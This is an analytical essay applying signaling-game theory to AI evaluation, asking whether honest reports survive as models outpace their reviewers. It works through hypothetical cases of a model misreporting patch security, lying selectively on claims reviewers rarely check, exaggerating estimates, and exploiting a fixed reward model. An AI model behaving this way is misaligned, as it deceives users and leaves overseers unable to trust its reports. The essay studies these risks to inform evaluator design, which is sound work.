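# Does a widening capability gap between AI models and their evaluators undermine honest signaling?

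## What keeps a signal honest, and what is the capability gap?

Signaling theory is the study of communication in which one party knows something the other does not. It has roots in economics, where Michael Spence modelled education as a signal of a worker's ability in 1973, and in biology, where Amotz Zahavi proposed that animals advertise their fitness through traits that burden them. The same situation arises when a person or a program judges an AI model's work with less information about it than the model has. Whether the model's claims stay honest as that difference grows depends on what kept them honest before.

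### Senders, receivers and messages

*Signaling Games* (Sobel, 2007) sets out the standard model. A sender observes a fact and sends a message, the signal. A receiver sees the message but not the fact, and takes an action. Each side's payoff depends on the fact, the action and, in some games, the message. Their rules for choosing messages and actions are in equilibrium when neither side could do better by changing its own rule alone.

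In Spence's case the worker is the sender, the employer is the receiver, education is the message and the wage is the action. Suppose half of all workers are able and worth 10 to an employer, and the other half are less able and worth nothing. A unit of education costs an able worker 1 and a less able worker 2. If employers pay 10 to anyone with at least 6 units and nothing to the rest, an able worker will spend 6 to gain 10, but a less able worker would have to spend 12 and so gets no education. The two types of worker therefore send different messages, which economists call a separating equilibrium, and the employer learns which workers are able.

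In a pooling equilibrium, all workers send the same signal. If employers ignore education, nobody buys any, everyone earns the average of 5, and employers learn nothing about individual workers. In partial pooling, only some types of worker send the same signal. For example, if a middle group also finds the degree worth its price, employers can infer only that a degree holder is not from the bottom group.

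If the workers could simply state their ability, they would all claim to be worth 10 to get the higher wage, and the employer would do best to disregard the claim. Economists call such claims cheap talk because they cost nothing, bind nobody and cannot be verified. In a babbling equilibrium, the messages carry no information and the receiver ignores them. Sobel points out that cheap talk always has such an equilibrium, even between parties with identical interests, because nobody gains by sending an informative message to someone who ignores it. Honesty therefore needs a reason to hold, and theorists have found three main ones.

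### Three supports of honesty

The simplest support for honest signaling is shared interest, because a sender who wants the same response to every fact as the receiver does would be hurt by its own lie. Godfrey-Smith and Martínez (2013), in *Communication and Common Interest*, give the example of hormones, which carry reliable signals between cells that mostly survive or die together. They define interests as completely shared when both parties rank the receiver's possible acts in the same order whatever the facts are. They measured partly shared interests, an economic version of which Vincent Crawford and Joel Sobel modelled in 1982, by counting the pairs of acts on which the two rankings disagree. They then generated 1,500 random games at each level of agreement, with messages that did not themselves affect payoffs, and searched for equilibria in which the receiver's acts vary with the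 facts. The proportion of games with at least one such equilibrium rose steadily as interests converged.

When signaler and receiver have different interests, a penalty that falls harder on liars can keep a signal honest. The Princess of Burundi cichlid, a fish that lives in cooperative groups, shows its readiness to fight with a dark stripe across the face, which it can darken or pale quickly and with little effort. Bachmann, Cortesi and colleagues (2017), in *Real‐time social selection maintains honesty of a dynamic visual signal*, altered the stripe artificially and placed each fish in front of a mirror. Fish with darkened stripes were more aggressive towards their reflections than fish with unaltered stripes were. The mirror ensured that the "rival" always matched the fish in size and condition, but it also meant that the experiment measured readiness to punish bluffers, not the harm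 a bluffer suffers in a real fight.

Zahavi's handicap principle held that a signal had to be wasteful to be believable, so honest senders had to bear a loss too. Számadó, Zachar and colleagues showed mathematically in *Honesty in signalling games is maintained by trade-offs rather than costs* (2023) that this is wrong as a general rule. At an honest equilibrium, sending the signal can leave an honest sender worse off, no worse off or better off. Honesty requires that a dishonest sender would lose more than it gained by switching to the better signal.

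*Condition-dependent trade-offs maintain honest signalling* (Számadó, Samu and Takács, 2022) supports this with an experiment on 196 students in Budapest. Senders of high or low quality tried to win a prize of 1,200 forints from a receiver who could not see their quality. In the key condition, the stronger signal cost low-quality senders 1,500 forints more than the weaker one, but cost high-quality senders only 200 more, so a low-quality sender who faked high quality lost 300 forints even after winning the prize. Signals matched quality 71% of the time in this condition, compared with 56% when the extra cost was the same for everyone and 49% when there was no extra cost. It made no significant difference whether high-quality senders paid for the strong signal, sent it free or received money for it. The costs encouraged honesty but did not guarantee it, and even in the key condition receivers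 made the right decision only 58% of the time.

A signal can also stay honest because the receiver can check it. A pianist who says she plays well can sit down and play. Checking can draw out the truth even from senders who would rather hide it, if they cannot make false claims and all want to look as good as possible. The best pianist gains by playing. The next best then gains by playing too, because staying silent would group her with weaker pianists, and the same reasoning applies down the line. However, as Sobel notes, a pianist can show that she plays at least this well but may be unable to show that she plays no better, because she could have played badly on purpose.

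Costs and checks overlap because some costs arise only when others respond to a false signal. The cichlid bears a cost for its false stripe only if other fish react to it. In Spence's model, education separates workers even if no employer ever catches a fraud, because the cost is part of getting the degree.

### Deception without intention

When a signal is dishonest, the receiver may act on a false belief in a way that benefits the sender. People ordinarily call this deception only if the sender intended it, which excludes a stick insect whose body fools predators. *Difficulties with Evaluating a Deception Detector for AIs* (2025) places the stick insect at the lowest of several levels of deception and a bluffing poker player at the highest, because the player acts on a belief about how the opponent will react. It is hard to say where a language model belongs on this scale. *When Do Large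 Language Models Exhibit Unsolicited Deception?* (2025) borrows a functional definition from animal research, on the grounds that nobody has settled whether it is useful to attribute intentions to these models.

*Alignment of Language Agents* (2021) gives one such definition, adapted from the biologists William Searcy and Stephen Nowicki. A signal is deceptive if it is false, the receiver's response to it benefits the sender, and that response would be appropriate if the signal were true. The adapted version also covers withholding a signal, because people expect AI systems to cooperate with them, while rival animals don't expect this of each other. For an AI system, "benefit" can mean a higher reward in training, which is easier to measure than an animal's fitness. A false statement that doesn't benefit the system is an error rather than deception.

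*AI Deception* (Chen, Fang, Ji and colleagues, 2025) defines functional deception as a signal that misleads the receiver to the sender's benefit and persists because of that benefit. The signal must become more likely as its benefit grows, recur in similar situations, and demonstrably change what the receiver does. A single lucky falsehood, such as an invented citation that happens to please one user, does not qualify.

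Definitions of deception differ on whether it must harm the receiver. The philosopher Brian Skyrms requires harm, according to *The Information in Emotion Communication* (2020), whereas *Alignment of Language Agents* counts white lies as deception. The wider definition is better suited to evaluating AI models, because an evaluator needs to know which statements are true even when a false one would do no harm.

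### From signaling games to training

Developers first train a large language model to predict text. They then usually refine it with reinforcement learning, in which an evaluator scores the model's outputs and an algorithm adjusts the model to make high-scoring kinds of output more likely. The evaluator may be a human rater, another language model, or a reward model, which is a program trained to predict human ratings.

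Suppose a developer asks a model to fix a bug in a website's login page. The model writes a patch, a small change to the code, and reports that the patch is correct and secure. The terms of the signaling game apply here as follows.

| Signaling game | Training | Code patch |
|---|---|---|
| Sender | The policy: the model's rule for turning inputs into outputs | The model that wrote the patch |
| Fact | Something that affects the output and that the evaluator cannot see | Whether the patch leaves a security hole |
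| Signal | The output | The report "correct and secure" |
| Receiver | The evaluator | The reviewer |
| Action | The score | Accepting or rejecting the work |
| Payoff | The reward | What the report earns in training |

The theory allows this use. *Explaining costly religious practices* observes that "payoff" can stand for fitness, utility or any other quantity that predicts what senders and receivers do. The models also mostly leave open whether evolution, imitation or learning moves the players towards equilibrium.

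Spence's model still fits language models only loosely, because his workers weigh up the price of a degree and a language model need not weigh up anything. *Content in Simple Signalling Systems* (Shea, Godfrey-Smith and Cao, 2017) describes how David Lewis first built his signaling model on rational choice, and how Skyrms later replaced the choice with natural selection or simple learning. Under either selection or learning, the consequences of a behaviour change the rule that produced it. If reports with the word "secure" score higher than reports with stated doubts, training will make the word more common, whether or not the model reasons about the advantage.

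Signaling theory fits the receiver less well than the sender. An employer who hires too many frauds stops trusting the degree, but a reward model that developers leave unchanged during training can keep rewarding false claims that people would learn to ignore. After training, the model being trained no longer receives reward, but it still applies what it learned, including in situations that no evaluator has scored. An equilibrium worked out for training is therefore at most a guide to what the model will do in everyday use.

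### The three parts of the capability gap

The capability gap is the extent to which a model exceeds its evaluator. It has three parts, and they need not grow together.

One part of the gap is factual knowledge. Suppose the patch relies on a software library that the reviewer has never read, and a rarely used function in that library passes user input straight to the database, where an attacker could use it to run commands. The model's training covered the library, so its output can reflect the danger, but the reviewer doesn't know the function exists. Differences like this are why people ask a model, and they do no damage on their own. If the report named the function, the reviewer could look it up and confirm the problem in minutes.

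Another part is the ability to check claims. The report's claims of "correct" and "secure" differ greatly in how easily the reviewer can check them. The reviewer can check "correct" by testing whether the login page accepts the right password and rejects a wrong one. "Secure" covers every input an attacker might try, so a single successful break-in disproves it, but no number of failed attempts can prove it. Only a mathematical proof about the code could do that. As with the pianist, only one of the two possibilities is easy to demonstrate. A model can show that a hole exists by supplying the input that opens it, but it has no comparable way to show that there are none. The detection probability, the chance that the evaluator recognises a given false claim as false, may therefore be close to one for "correct" and close to zero for "secure".

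The last part is predicting what the evaluator will accept. Over many scored patches, a model's reports can come to fit the reviewers' habits. For example, reviewers may approve work that has passing tests and a short, confident summary, and seldom open the library files. A model can learn this pattern without knowing whether the patch is secure. If it also knows about the hole, it can deceive selectively, by making accurate statements about the things reviewers tend to check and false ones about the rest.

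A conflict of interest is separate from a capability gap. If the score rose only when the patch was secure, a model far ahead of its reviewer in all three respects would gain nothing from a false report. The conflict arises when the score depends on what the reviewer believes about the patch and that belief can be wrong.

### The claim under test

Typing "secure" is no harder when the word is false, so the report lacks the built-in difficulty that helps keep a degree honest. The reviewer can penalise false reports, but, like the cichlid's rivals, only by reacting to them. Once the reviewer can't tell true reports from false ones, the penalties no longer fall specifically on liars, and the report has neither built-in difficulty nor targeted penalties to keep it honest. The claim under test is that only the third support, shared interest, remains when checks fail. If so, a model whose reward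 departs from the user's interest should become vaguer, use the same message for different facts, or deceive selectively.

There are two reasons for caution. The first is that Godfrey-Smith and Martínez found a small number of games in which free messages carry information even though sender and receiver rank the acts in opposite orders whatever the facts. In one game they constructed, the receiver's acts reflected 0.67 bits of information about the facts, out of a possible 1.58. That equilibrium was fragile, because the receiver could stop using the information without losing anything, but it shows that the claim is not a theorem. The second is that a lying cost need not depend on getting caught. Earlier training may have left a model with a disposition against false statements that operates whether or not anyone can check them, and we cannot tell from theory alone how long such a disposition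 lasts once false reports are rewarded more than true ones.

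## If nothing can be checked, does a better-informed sender reveal less?

When messages are free and nobody can check them, how much a sender reveals depends on how closely its interests match the receiver's. *Strategic Information Transmission* (Crawford and Sobel, 1982) shows that when those interests match only partly, the sender reports which of several ranges the truth lies in, but not where in that range. *Corrigendum to Crawford and Sobel (1982) “Strategic Information Transmission”* (Kono and Kandori, 2021) corrects mistakes in the original proof, and the theorem still holds.

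### Why vague claims survive and exact ones do not

Suppose a user asks an AI model how many hours of testing a piece of software needs. The model knows the number. The user knows only that it lies between 0 and 100, with every value equally likely, and wants to buy exactly the number needed. The model wants the user to buy 4 hours more than that, because its training rewarded software that didn't fail and ignored the cost of testing. Each side's loss is the square of the difference between the hours bought and the hours it wanted, so an error of 10 hours is four times as bad as an error of 5.

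The user cannot rely on an exact figure. If they believed the model's number, the model would do best to add 4. If they subtracted 4 to compensate, the model would do best to add 8, and so on without end.

Now suppose the model has only four messages: "under 1 hour", "1 to 18", "18 to 51" and "51 to 100". The user responds to each by buying the midpoint, which is 0.5, 9.5, 34.5 or 75.5 hours. If the software needs 15 hours, the model does best if the user buys 19, which is 4 more than needed. The true message leads the user to buy 9.5 hours. The next one up raises that by 25 hours to 34.5, which is further from 19, so the model does better by telling the truth.

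Each boundary has to fall where the model is indifferent between the messages on either side. When the need is exactly 18 hours, the model's preferred figure is 22, which is 12.5 away from both 9.5 and 34.5. If it preferred the upper message at 18, it would also prefer it at 17.9, and so would not always send "1 to 18" when the need is in that range. If it preferred the lower message at 18, it would also send "1 to 18" when the need is slightly above 18.

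To put this generally, let two neighbouring ranges, or cells, run from x to y and from y to z, and let b be the bias, the distance between the response the sender wants and the one that is best for the receiver. A sender at the boundary y is indifferent when its preferred response, y + b, lies halfway between the two midpoints:

y + b = ½ × [(x + y)/2 + (y + z)/2]

This rearranges to z − y = (y − x) + 4b, so each cell is 4b longer than the one below it. The factor is 4 because lengthening the upper cell by an hour moves its midpoint up by half an hour and the point halfway between the two midpoints up by a quarter of an hour. In the example, where b is 4 hours, the cells are 1, 17, 33 and 49 hours long. The messages are least precise at the top of the range, the direction in which the model has an incentive to exaggerate.

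This is partial pooling, and it doesn't mislead the user. They buy the right number of hours on average and lose only because the messages are imprecise. The wording doesn't matter. If the model sent "75 hours" whenever the need was above 51, a user who knew this would learn just as much as from "more than 51 hours." The theory therefore predicts how many different facts share a message, not whether the message sounds vague.

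### How many cells fit

If the shortest cell has length w, N cells have a total length of Nw + 2bN(N − 1), which must equal L, the width of the range of facts that only the sender can tell apart. Since w must be positive, N cells fit only if 2bN(N − 1) is less than L. With a bias b of 4 hours and a range L of 100 hours, four cells fit because 2 × 4 × 4 × 3 is 96, but five don't because 2 × 4 × 5 × 4 is 160.

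Two cells fit only if 4b is less than L, so communication fails once the bias reaches a quarter of the range. For example, if software needs no testing, a model with a bias of 25 hours wants the user to buy 25 hours. If the model admits the truth, the user buys none, and if it says nothing useful, the user buys 50. Both outcomes are equally far from 25, so the model has no reason to admit the truth, and with any larger bias it would prefer not to.

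Equilibria with fewer cells also exist, including the babbling equilibrium with only one. Economists usually study the equilibrium with the most cells because both sides do better in it on average. The figures below are for that equilibrium, so they show the most that this kind of talk can achieve.

### Widening the range

The receiver's average loss with N cells is

L²/(12N²) + b²(N² − 1)/3

The first term is what the receiver would lose if all the cells were the same length. The second is the extra loss because the bias makes them unequal. When L is large compared with b, the best N is close to the square root of L/(2b), each term is about bL/6, and the total loss is about bL/3.

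Without any message, the receiver would choose the middle of the range and lose L²/12 on average, which is the variance of the facts. Dividing bL/3 by L²/12 gives 4b/L, which is roughly the share of the original uncertainty that remains after the sender has spoken. The true share is never higher than 4b/L as long as communication is possible.

The table applies these formulas to three cases, in units of 100 hours. The last column gives the loss if the receiver lets the sender decide.

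| | Bias (b) | Range (L) | Cells | Loss from talk | Share of prior variance | Loss from delegation |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 0.04 | 1 | 4 | 0.0132 | 16% | 0.0016 |
| Wider range, same bias | 0.04 | 4 | 7 | 0.0528 | 4% | 0.0016 |
| Wider range, larger bias | 0.16 | 4 | 4 | 0.211 | 16% | 0.0256 |

In this example, the better-informed sender reveals more, so a knowledge gap does not by itself end honest talk. When the range grows from 100 hours to 400 and the bias stays at 4 hours, the model sends seven different messages instead of four. These messages remove 96% of the user's uncertainty, up from 84%. The user's typical error (the square root of the average loss) still doubles, from about 11.5 hours to 23, because the user started with far more uncertainty.

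If the bias also grows fourfold, the improvement disappears. The model is back to four messages, the same 16% of the uncertainty remains, and the typical error is 46 hours. If the bias grew faster than the range, it would eventually reach a quarter of the range and communication would stop. The outcome therefore depends on whether bias grows with the range, which can't be predicted from the theory because it takes both as given. The bias would be fixed if a model learned in training to favour 4 spare hours on every job, but it would grow if the model learned to favour more slack wherever projects vary more.

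Whether the user is worse off also depends on how the gap opened. Suppose nobody could tell where in a 400-hour range a project's testing needs fell, and then the model learned to. With a bias of 4 hours, the user's loss falls from 1.33 to 0.0528. Now suppose instead that the user could once place each project within the right 100 hours without help, but projects have become too unfamiliar for that. With the same bias, the user's loss rises from 0.0132 to 0.0528, even though the gap ends up as wide as in the first case.

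### Handing over the decision

The user could let the model buy the testing instead of asking it for a figure. The model would buy 4 hours too many every time, so the user's loss would be b², however wide the range is.

With evenly spread facts and squared losses, delegation beats talk whenever talk conveys anything. With two or more cells, the second term of the loss formula is at least b², which is the whole loss from delegation, and the first term adds to it. When b is too large for talk to convey anything, delegation still beats deciding alone until b reaches about 0.29L. *Authority and Communication in Organizations* (Dessein, 2002) shows more generally that a principal, the party with the right to decide, does better to delegate than to communicate as long as the conflict of interest is not too large relative to the principal's uncertainty.

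If the bias stays fixed, a wider gap therefore strengthens the case for delegation. The user loses about 8 times as much with talk as with delegation when the range is 100 hours, and 33 times as much when it is 400. If the bias grows in proportion to the range, the ratio stays at about 8.

In return, the user can no longer correct the model's decision. If they could see the purchase and change it, they would cut it by 4 hours, the model would adjust for the cut, and both would be back to cheap talk. According to Dessein, even keeping a veto usually leaves the principal worse off unless the conflict of interest is extreme. The user also can't use anything they know themselves, and their errors no longer average out, because they always buy too much.

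Delegation is also riskier if the user has misjudged the bias. A user who keeps the decision can ignore the model and guess, which limits their average loss to L²/12, but delegating removes that limit. A bias of 16 hours causes 16 times the loss of a bias of 4 hours, and a bias as wide as the range causes 12 times the loss from guessing. This makes it much harder to justify delegating to an AI system whose bias nobody has measured.

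The advantage of delegation depends on the decision being a matter of degree. *Accept or Reject* analyses yes-or-no decisions and finds that talk and delegation lead to the same outcome when the receiver has no information of its own. The sender recommends everything it wants accepted, including some work below the receiver's standard. The receiver accepts these recommendations because the work is good enough on average, and it accepts more substandard work when the sender is more biased. A reviewer who must accept or reject a code patch, and cannot judge it, is in much the same position. Keeping the right to reject gains the reviewer nothing if the best policy is always to follow the recommendation.

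### Receivers who know something themselves

Evaluators usually know something about the work they judge. In most of the models economists have built, a better-informed evaluator hears less of the truth.

In *Communication with Two-sided Asymmetric Information*, Chen (2009) gave the receiver a private signal, either "high" or "low", about a fact between 0 and 1. The chance of "high" rises steadily from 25% at 0 to 75% at 1. When the sender's bias is 0.15, a receiver without the signal hears whether the fact is above or below 0.2. With the signal, the boundary moves down to 0.183, which makes the two intervals even less equal. The signal leaves the receiver worse off, and the receiver might choose to go without it if the sender could see that choice.

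*Cheap Talk With Two-Sided Private Information* (Moreno de Barreda, 2024) explains why with a small example. The fact is 0, ½ or 1, with equal probability, and the sender wants a response ⅓ higher than the truth. If the receiver has no information of its own, the sender reveals the fact when it is 0 and sends one shared message for ½ and 1. The receiver responds to the shared message with ¾. When the fact is 0, the sender wants ⅓, so it prefers the response of 0 that it gets by revealing the fact.

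Now the receiver also gets a signal that is right 70% of the time. If the fact is 0 and the sender claims that it is higher, the signal will usually point to 0. The receiver then settles on ½, the lower of the two values that the message allows, which is close to what the sender wants. Because the signal partly corrects the exaggeration without punishing the sender, exaggerating becomes safe and attractive. The sender therefore exaggerates, and the receiver learns to ignore the claim. The receiver's average loss rises from 0.042 to 0.071, even though it knows more than before.

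A private signal also has an opposite effect. The sender can no longer predict exactly how the receiver will respond, especially to a vague message, so a sender that dislikes risk may choose to be more precise. Moreno de Barreda proves that, with squared losses, the first effect is always stronger at the boundaries between cells. For any bias, a precise enough signal ends communication entirely. The only case she found where the signal helped had a far more risk-averse sender, which separated only the lowest 1.2% of the range from the rest.

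She also calculated what happens when the receiver's signal equals the truth plus normally distributed noise, with a bias of 0.05 and a range of 1. The sender reveals nothing if the standard deviation of the noise is below about 0.09, uses two distinct messages if it is between 0.09 and 0.19, and uses three if it is higher, as many as with an uninformed receiver. In this model, the sender reveals more as the receiver's own information gets worse.

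A receiver with a very precise signal is still better off than one with no signal, because it learns nothing from the sender but hardly needs to. A receiver with a moderately precise signal is worse off, because it knows enough to discourage honest talk but not enough to do without it. In this example, the signal lowers the receiver's average loss only if the standard deviation of the noise is below about 0.17. Above that level the harm can be slight. At a standard deviation of 0.3, the average loss is 0.0162, compared with 0.0159 with no signal.

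Moreno de Barreda shows that investigating only when the sender's message is too vague to act on can make the sender reveal even less. For biases between 1/12 and 1/4 of the range, and for some costs of information, a receiver who pays for information only after the vaguer message learns less from the sender than one who gets the information free. A sender at the boundary between the two messages benefits from an investigation and can trigger one by being vague.

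The models differ on whether knowledge can leave the receiver worse off on average. In *Expert advice for amateurs* (Lai, 2014), the receiver knows whether the fact lies above or below a private threshold. The sender again gives more biased advice, and some receivers lose more from this than they gain from their knowledge. But *Essays on Strategic Information Transmission* (Lai, 2009) averaged over all the thresholds a receiver might have and found that knowledge always helped. The loss of honest advice seems to be the more robust finding, while the overall harm depends on exactly what the receiver knows.

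The effect is starkest in yes-or-no decisions. In *Cheap Talk with an Informed Receiver* (Ishida and Shimizu, 2009), each side gains 1 if the decision is right and a smaller bonus if it is the decision that side favours. The sender's message affects the decision only when it contradicts the receiver's own signal. If the two signals are equally accurate and disagree, both answers are equally likely, so pushing for the decision the sender favours doesn't make a wrong decision more likely. The message then conveys no information, however small the bonus. If the sender is right 90% of the time and the bonus is 0.1, the paper's formula implies that communication stops once the receiver is right more than about 88% of the time. Honesty in this model depends on the sender being better informed than the receiver, because a sender that knows much more has more to lose by misleading the receiver.

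The same two economists, Ishida and Shimizu, later found a case where the receiver's knowledge helps communication. In *Can More Information Facilitate Communication?* (2012), the receiver's signal is either exactly right or completely random, and the receiver cannot tell which. If the signal fits the sender's message, the receiver trusts the signal more and moves towards it. If it doesn't fit, the receiver assumes that the signal is random and relies on the message alone. A sender who exaggerates therefore moves the receiver further than the sender wanted, whereas an honest sender benefits from the receiver's knowledge. Even at a bias of a quarter of the range, where an uninformed receiver would learn nothing from the sender, a signal with any chance of being right allows some honest communication.

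Whether a model reveals less to a better-informed evaluator thus depends on how the evaluator's knowledge can be wrong. The model will tend to reveal less to an evaluator whose estimates are rough but usually near the truth, because those estimates reduce the effect of exaggeration. It may reveal more to an evaluator whose test is either exactly right or irrelevant, provided the evaluator distrusts the test rather than the model when the two disagree.

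An evaluator might try to discourage exaggeration by telling the sender what it knows before asking for advice. Chen shows that it usually cannot do this credibly. A receiver who expects a high number responds more strongly to every message, which gives the sender less reason to exaggerate. Every receiver would therefore claim to expect a high number. *Two-sided Strategic Information Transmission* (Chiba and Hori, 2020) studies a setting where each side knows something different and the best decision depends on both. The receiver can then speak credibly, but in the main cases the paper studies, this doesn't improve the sender's advice.

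Noise unrelated to the facts can be more useful than knowledge. *Noisy talk* finds that a small risk of garbled messages can leave the players better off at almost every level of bias, assuming that all possible states of the facts are equally likely and that losses grow with the square of the error.

### What the model leaves out

In Crawford and Sobel's model, the receiver knows the size of the sender's bias, and needs to know it to work out which facts lie behind each message. But Moreno de Barreda cites several models in which uncertainty about the bias allows more communication, because an unsure receiver reacts less strongly to what the sender says. Even so, the receivers in those models know which biases are possible and how likely each one is, which is more than most evaluators of AI models know.

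The bias is also limited, since the model in the testing example does best with 4 extra hours and would do worse with 50. A sender that always gains from a higher response, as Spence's workers do, has no boundary where it is indifferent between messages, because the message that brings the highest response is best whatever the facts are. It therefore reveals nothing, however narrow the range. A model that gains from every extra point an evaluator awards is closer to this case than to Crawford and Sobel's.

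In Crawford and Sobel's model, the facts form a single number, and the receiver knows what each response would lead to. Real advice often concerns choices whose consequences the receiver doesn't understand. Aybas and Callander (2024), in *Cheap Talk in Complex Environments*, study a setting with many possible actions and much that is unknown, and find an equilibrium in which the sender gets exactly the outcome it would have chosen with full authority. This equilibrium is efficient, unlike those in Crawford and Sobel's model, but it favours the sender. In the testing example, a user who knows that the model favours 4 extra hours can subtract them, but a user who receives a recommended design for a whole system may not know which change would remove the model's bias. A gap of this kind can therefore produce the same outcome as delegating the decision to the sender, even when the receiver hasn't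 done so.

Crawford and Sobel also take the sender's knowledge as fixed. In *Communication with Endogenous Information Acquisition* (2018), learning takes the sender effort, and learning in less detail takes less. The sender reports everything it learns, but it doesn't learn the details it would have withheld. An AI model that has to run tests before it can answer might likewise skip the ones that would show whether a project needs 60 hours or 90. Its reports would be completely honest but vague. The receiver can do much better if it controls what the sender learns. In Ivanov and Sam's *Cheap talk with private signal structures*, the receiver secretly chooses at random between two ways of informing the sender, each of which reveals the facts perfectly, and obtains all the sender's information whatever the sender's bias.

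Finally, the receiver in the standard model interprets every message correctly. Suppose instead that the user in the testing example believes whatever figure the model gives. The model adds 4 hours to the truth and the user buys what it asks for. The messages are now precise and false, and they benefit the model at the user's expense, so they meet the functional definition of deception. Yet the user loses only about b², the same as under delegation and much less than a sceptical user who can get only vague answers. Trusting the model does little harm while the bias is small, but a user who believes every figure won't notice if the bias grows. A reward model that stays fixed during training is more like this user than like Crawford and Sobel's receiver, so with such an evaluator the theory predicts exact figures that are too high rather than vague ones.

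## What happens to honesty as detection gets weaker?

Crawford and Sobel's model does not include checking, but most evaluators can catch some false claims. Even occasional checks can keep a sender honest if the penalty for being caught lying is large enough.

Suppose an AI model has written a patch that contains a security hole. If it admits the hole, it gains and loses nothing. If it reports that the patch is secure, it gains g when the reviewer believes the report and loses F when the reviewer recognises the lie, which happens with probability p. Lying therefore brings (1 − p)g − pF on average, and honesty does at least as well when

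pF ≥ (1 − p)g

To deter lying, the penalty must be at least g(1 − p)/p, where g is the gain from an undetected lie and p is the probability of catching it. A reviewer who catches half of all lies needs a penalty of g, one who catches a tenth needs 9g, and one who catches a hundredth needs 99g.

The inequality has no term for how much the model knows, so a wider knowledge gap weakens honesty here only if it makes lies harder to detect. A stronger conflict of interest separately raises g, the gain from lying. Doubling g doubles the penalty needed to deter lying, whatever the value of p.

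Evaluators often cannot raise the penalty far enough. Suppose a reviewer gives scores from 0 to 10, and a believed report of "secure" earns 10, an admitted hole 6 and a detected lie 0. The gain from lying, g, is then 4 and the loss if caught, F, is 6, so the reviewer has to catch at least 40% of lies to deter lying. Raising the score for an admission to 9 lowers g to 1 and raises F to 9, which reduces the required detection rate to 10%. However, a patch with an admitted hole then scores almost as well as a secure one, so training gives the model little reason to close the hole.

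Large penalties also hurt honest senders when the reviewer makes mistakes. If the reviewer wrongly flags a true report of "secure" with probability f, the report is worth making only if (1 − f)g is at least fF. With a penalty of 99g, f can be no higher than 1%. A penalty deters lies without deterring true reports only if g/(g + F) is between f and p. As the reviewer becomes less able to tell true reports from false ones, p falls towards f, and eventually no penalty meets this condition.

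### Lying where checks are weak

The chance of detection, p, differs from claim to claim, as it did for "correct" and "secure" in the login patch. If the penalty F is four times the gain g, lying benefits the sender on average when p is below g/(g + F), which is 0.2. A sender that knows how p varies will lie only about claims below that level.

Suppose p varies evenly across claims between 0 and some maximum. With a maximum of 1, lying is worth the risk on 20% of claims. If the work becomes harder to review and the maximum drops to 0.4, lying is worth the risk on 50% of claims, and at 0.2 it is worth the risk on all of them. The sender will lie on fewer claims than this, because sometimes the truth is what it wants to report anyway.

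The sender lies only where p is between 0 and 0.2, so if unwelcome truths are equally common at every level of p, the reviewer catches only a tenth of the lies in all three cases. A reviewer who judges the sender's honesty by the claims easiest to check will find no lies.

To deceive selectively, a sender must be able to tell which claims the reviewer can check. A sender that can't tell has to go by the average p. If the maximum p is 1, the average is 0.5, and this sender does best to be honest about everything. Learning to predict the reviewer would make it dishonest about a fifth of its claims, even with the reviewer's checks unchanged. When checks are weaker, the same ability can make a sender more honest. If the maximum p is 0.3, the average is 0.15, and a sender that can't tell the claims apart does best to lie about all of them, while a sender that can tell them apart will still be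 honest about a third.

Reviewers can make their checks less predictable, which pushes the sender back towards the average. But this helps only with claims they can check. For example, opening library files at random doesn't help a reviewer who wouldn't recognise a flaw in them.

### Exaggeration and the top of the scale

The cost of a lie can also depend on its size. *Strategic Communication with Lying Costs* (Kartik, 2008) adds a lying cost to Crawford and Sobel's model, and in its main example this cost grows with the square of the distance between the claim and the truth. The cost can come from penalties for detected lies, the effort of falsifying evidence or an aversion to lying. If it comes only from penalties, halving the probability of detection halves it.

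In the earlier example, a user needs to buy between 0 and 100 hours of software testing, and the model advising them wants them to buy 4 hours more than they need. The parameter k is the model's penalty for reporting a false figure, divided by its penalty for an equally large gap between the actual purchase and the one it wants. At k = 0.4, overstating the user's need by 10 hours carries 40% of the penalty of a purchase 10 hours away from the one the model wants.

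At that cost, a model that knows the software needs 40 hours reports 50. The user expects the exaggeration and buys 40. The model can't do better by reporting 40, because the user would take that to mean about 30. It has to exaggerate enough to distinguish each need from smaller ones, until its reports reach the maximum of 100. When the software needs more than about 88 hours, the model always reports 100, and the user buys about 94.

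Solving Kartik's equations for this bias of 4 hours shows what happens as lies become cheaper.

| Lying cost (k) | True need behind a report of "50 hours" | Needs the user can work out exactly | User's typical error |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.4 | 40 hours | 0 to 88 hours | 1.1 hours |
| 0.04 | 11 hours | 0 to 35 hours | 7.3 hours |
| 0.004 | 1 hour | 0 to 5 hours | 11.0 hours |
| 0 | No fixed meaning | None | 11.5 hours |

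Honesty declines gradually here. If the reviewer's chance of detecting a lie falls from 50% to 5% and the penalties stay the same, k falls tenfold, for example from the first row to the second. The model then makes the top claim for more facts. In the second and third rows, it reports 100 hours for all of these facts, though it can still sort them into three broad groups by adding remarks that carry no penalty.

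With a larger bias, a small lying cost may have no effect. If the bias is more than a quarter of the range, talk conveys no information when lying has no cost. Kartik shows that lying costs restore some information only when k exceeds the bias minus a quarter, with the bias measured as a fraction of the range. For a bias of 30 hours, k has to be above 0.05. Below that, the model reports 100 hours whatever the software needs.

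The case for letting the sender decide is also weaker when the sender loses more by lying. Kartik's calculations suggest that once k reaches 0.25, the receiver does better by listening to the sender than by delegating, whatever the sender's level of bias.

The pooling at the top depends on the scale having an end. In a 2007 model by Kartik, Ottaviani and Squintani, claims have no upper limit, and different facts can always produce different messages as long as lying has some downside for the speaker. Evaluations of AI models usually have a limit, because a score can't exceed full marks and stated confidence can't exceed 100%.

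### A stable mixture of truth and lies

In Kartik's model, the receiver is never misled, because every exaggeration is predictable. But lies can succeed when a reviewer must accept or reject the work and can't tell which claims are false.

Suppose a third of patches are secure, and a reviewer gains as much by accepting a secure patch as they lose by accepting an insecure one. The penalty is again 4g, but the reviewer catches only 10% of lies, too few to deter lying. If every insecure patch came with a false claim that it was secure, the reviewer would do best to reject every patch. If none did, the reviewer would accept every patch claimed to be secure, which would make lying worthwhile.

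In equilibrium, about 56% of insecure patches come with a false claim, so half of the claims that pass the reviewer's checks are true. The reviewer accepts 44% of the claims that pass, which makes lying exactly as good as admitting that the patch is insecure. This acceptance rate is pF divided by (1 − p)g, the ratio of the two sides of the inequality for honesty.

If p falls to 0.01, the acceptance rate drops to 4%, but the share of insecure patches with a false claim hardly changes, at 51%. Weaker detection reduces trust much more than it increases lying. This also hurts senders with secure patches, because the reviewer now rejects 96% of their true claims. The messages are still somewhat informative, but they don't benefit the reviewer in this example, because accepting a claim is no better on average than rejecting it.

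This outcome requires a reviewer who becomes less trusting. A reward model that accepts every claim it doesn't recognise as false will not become less trusting, so every sender with an insecure patch gains by lying once p drops below 0.2.

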